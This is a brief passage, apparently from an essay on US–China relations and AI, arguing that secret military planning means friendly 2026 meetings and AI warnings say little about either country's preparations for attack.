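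They also might not learn of any plans to attack, since governments can keep such discussions secret for decades, as the US government did with much of its 1960s debate about bombing China's nuclear facilities. Friendly meetings and warnings about AI in 2026 are weak evidence about what military planners in either country are preparing.
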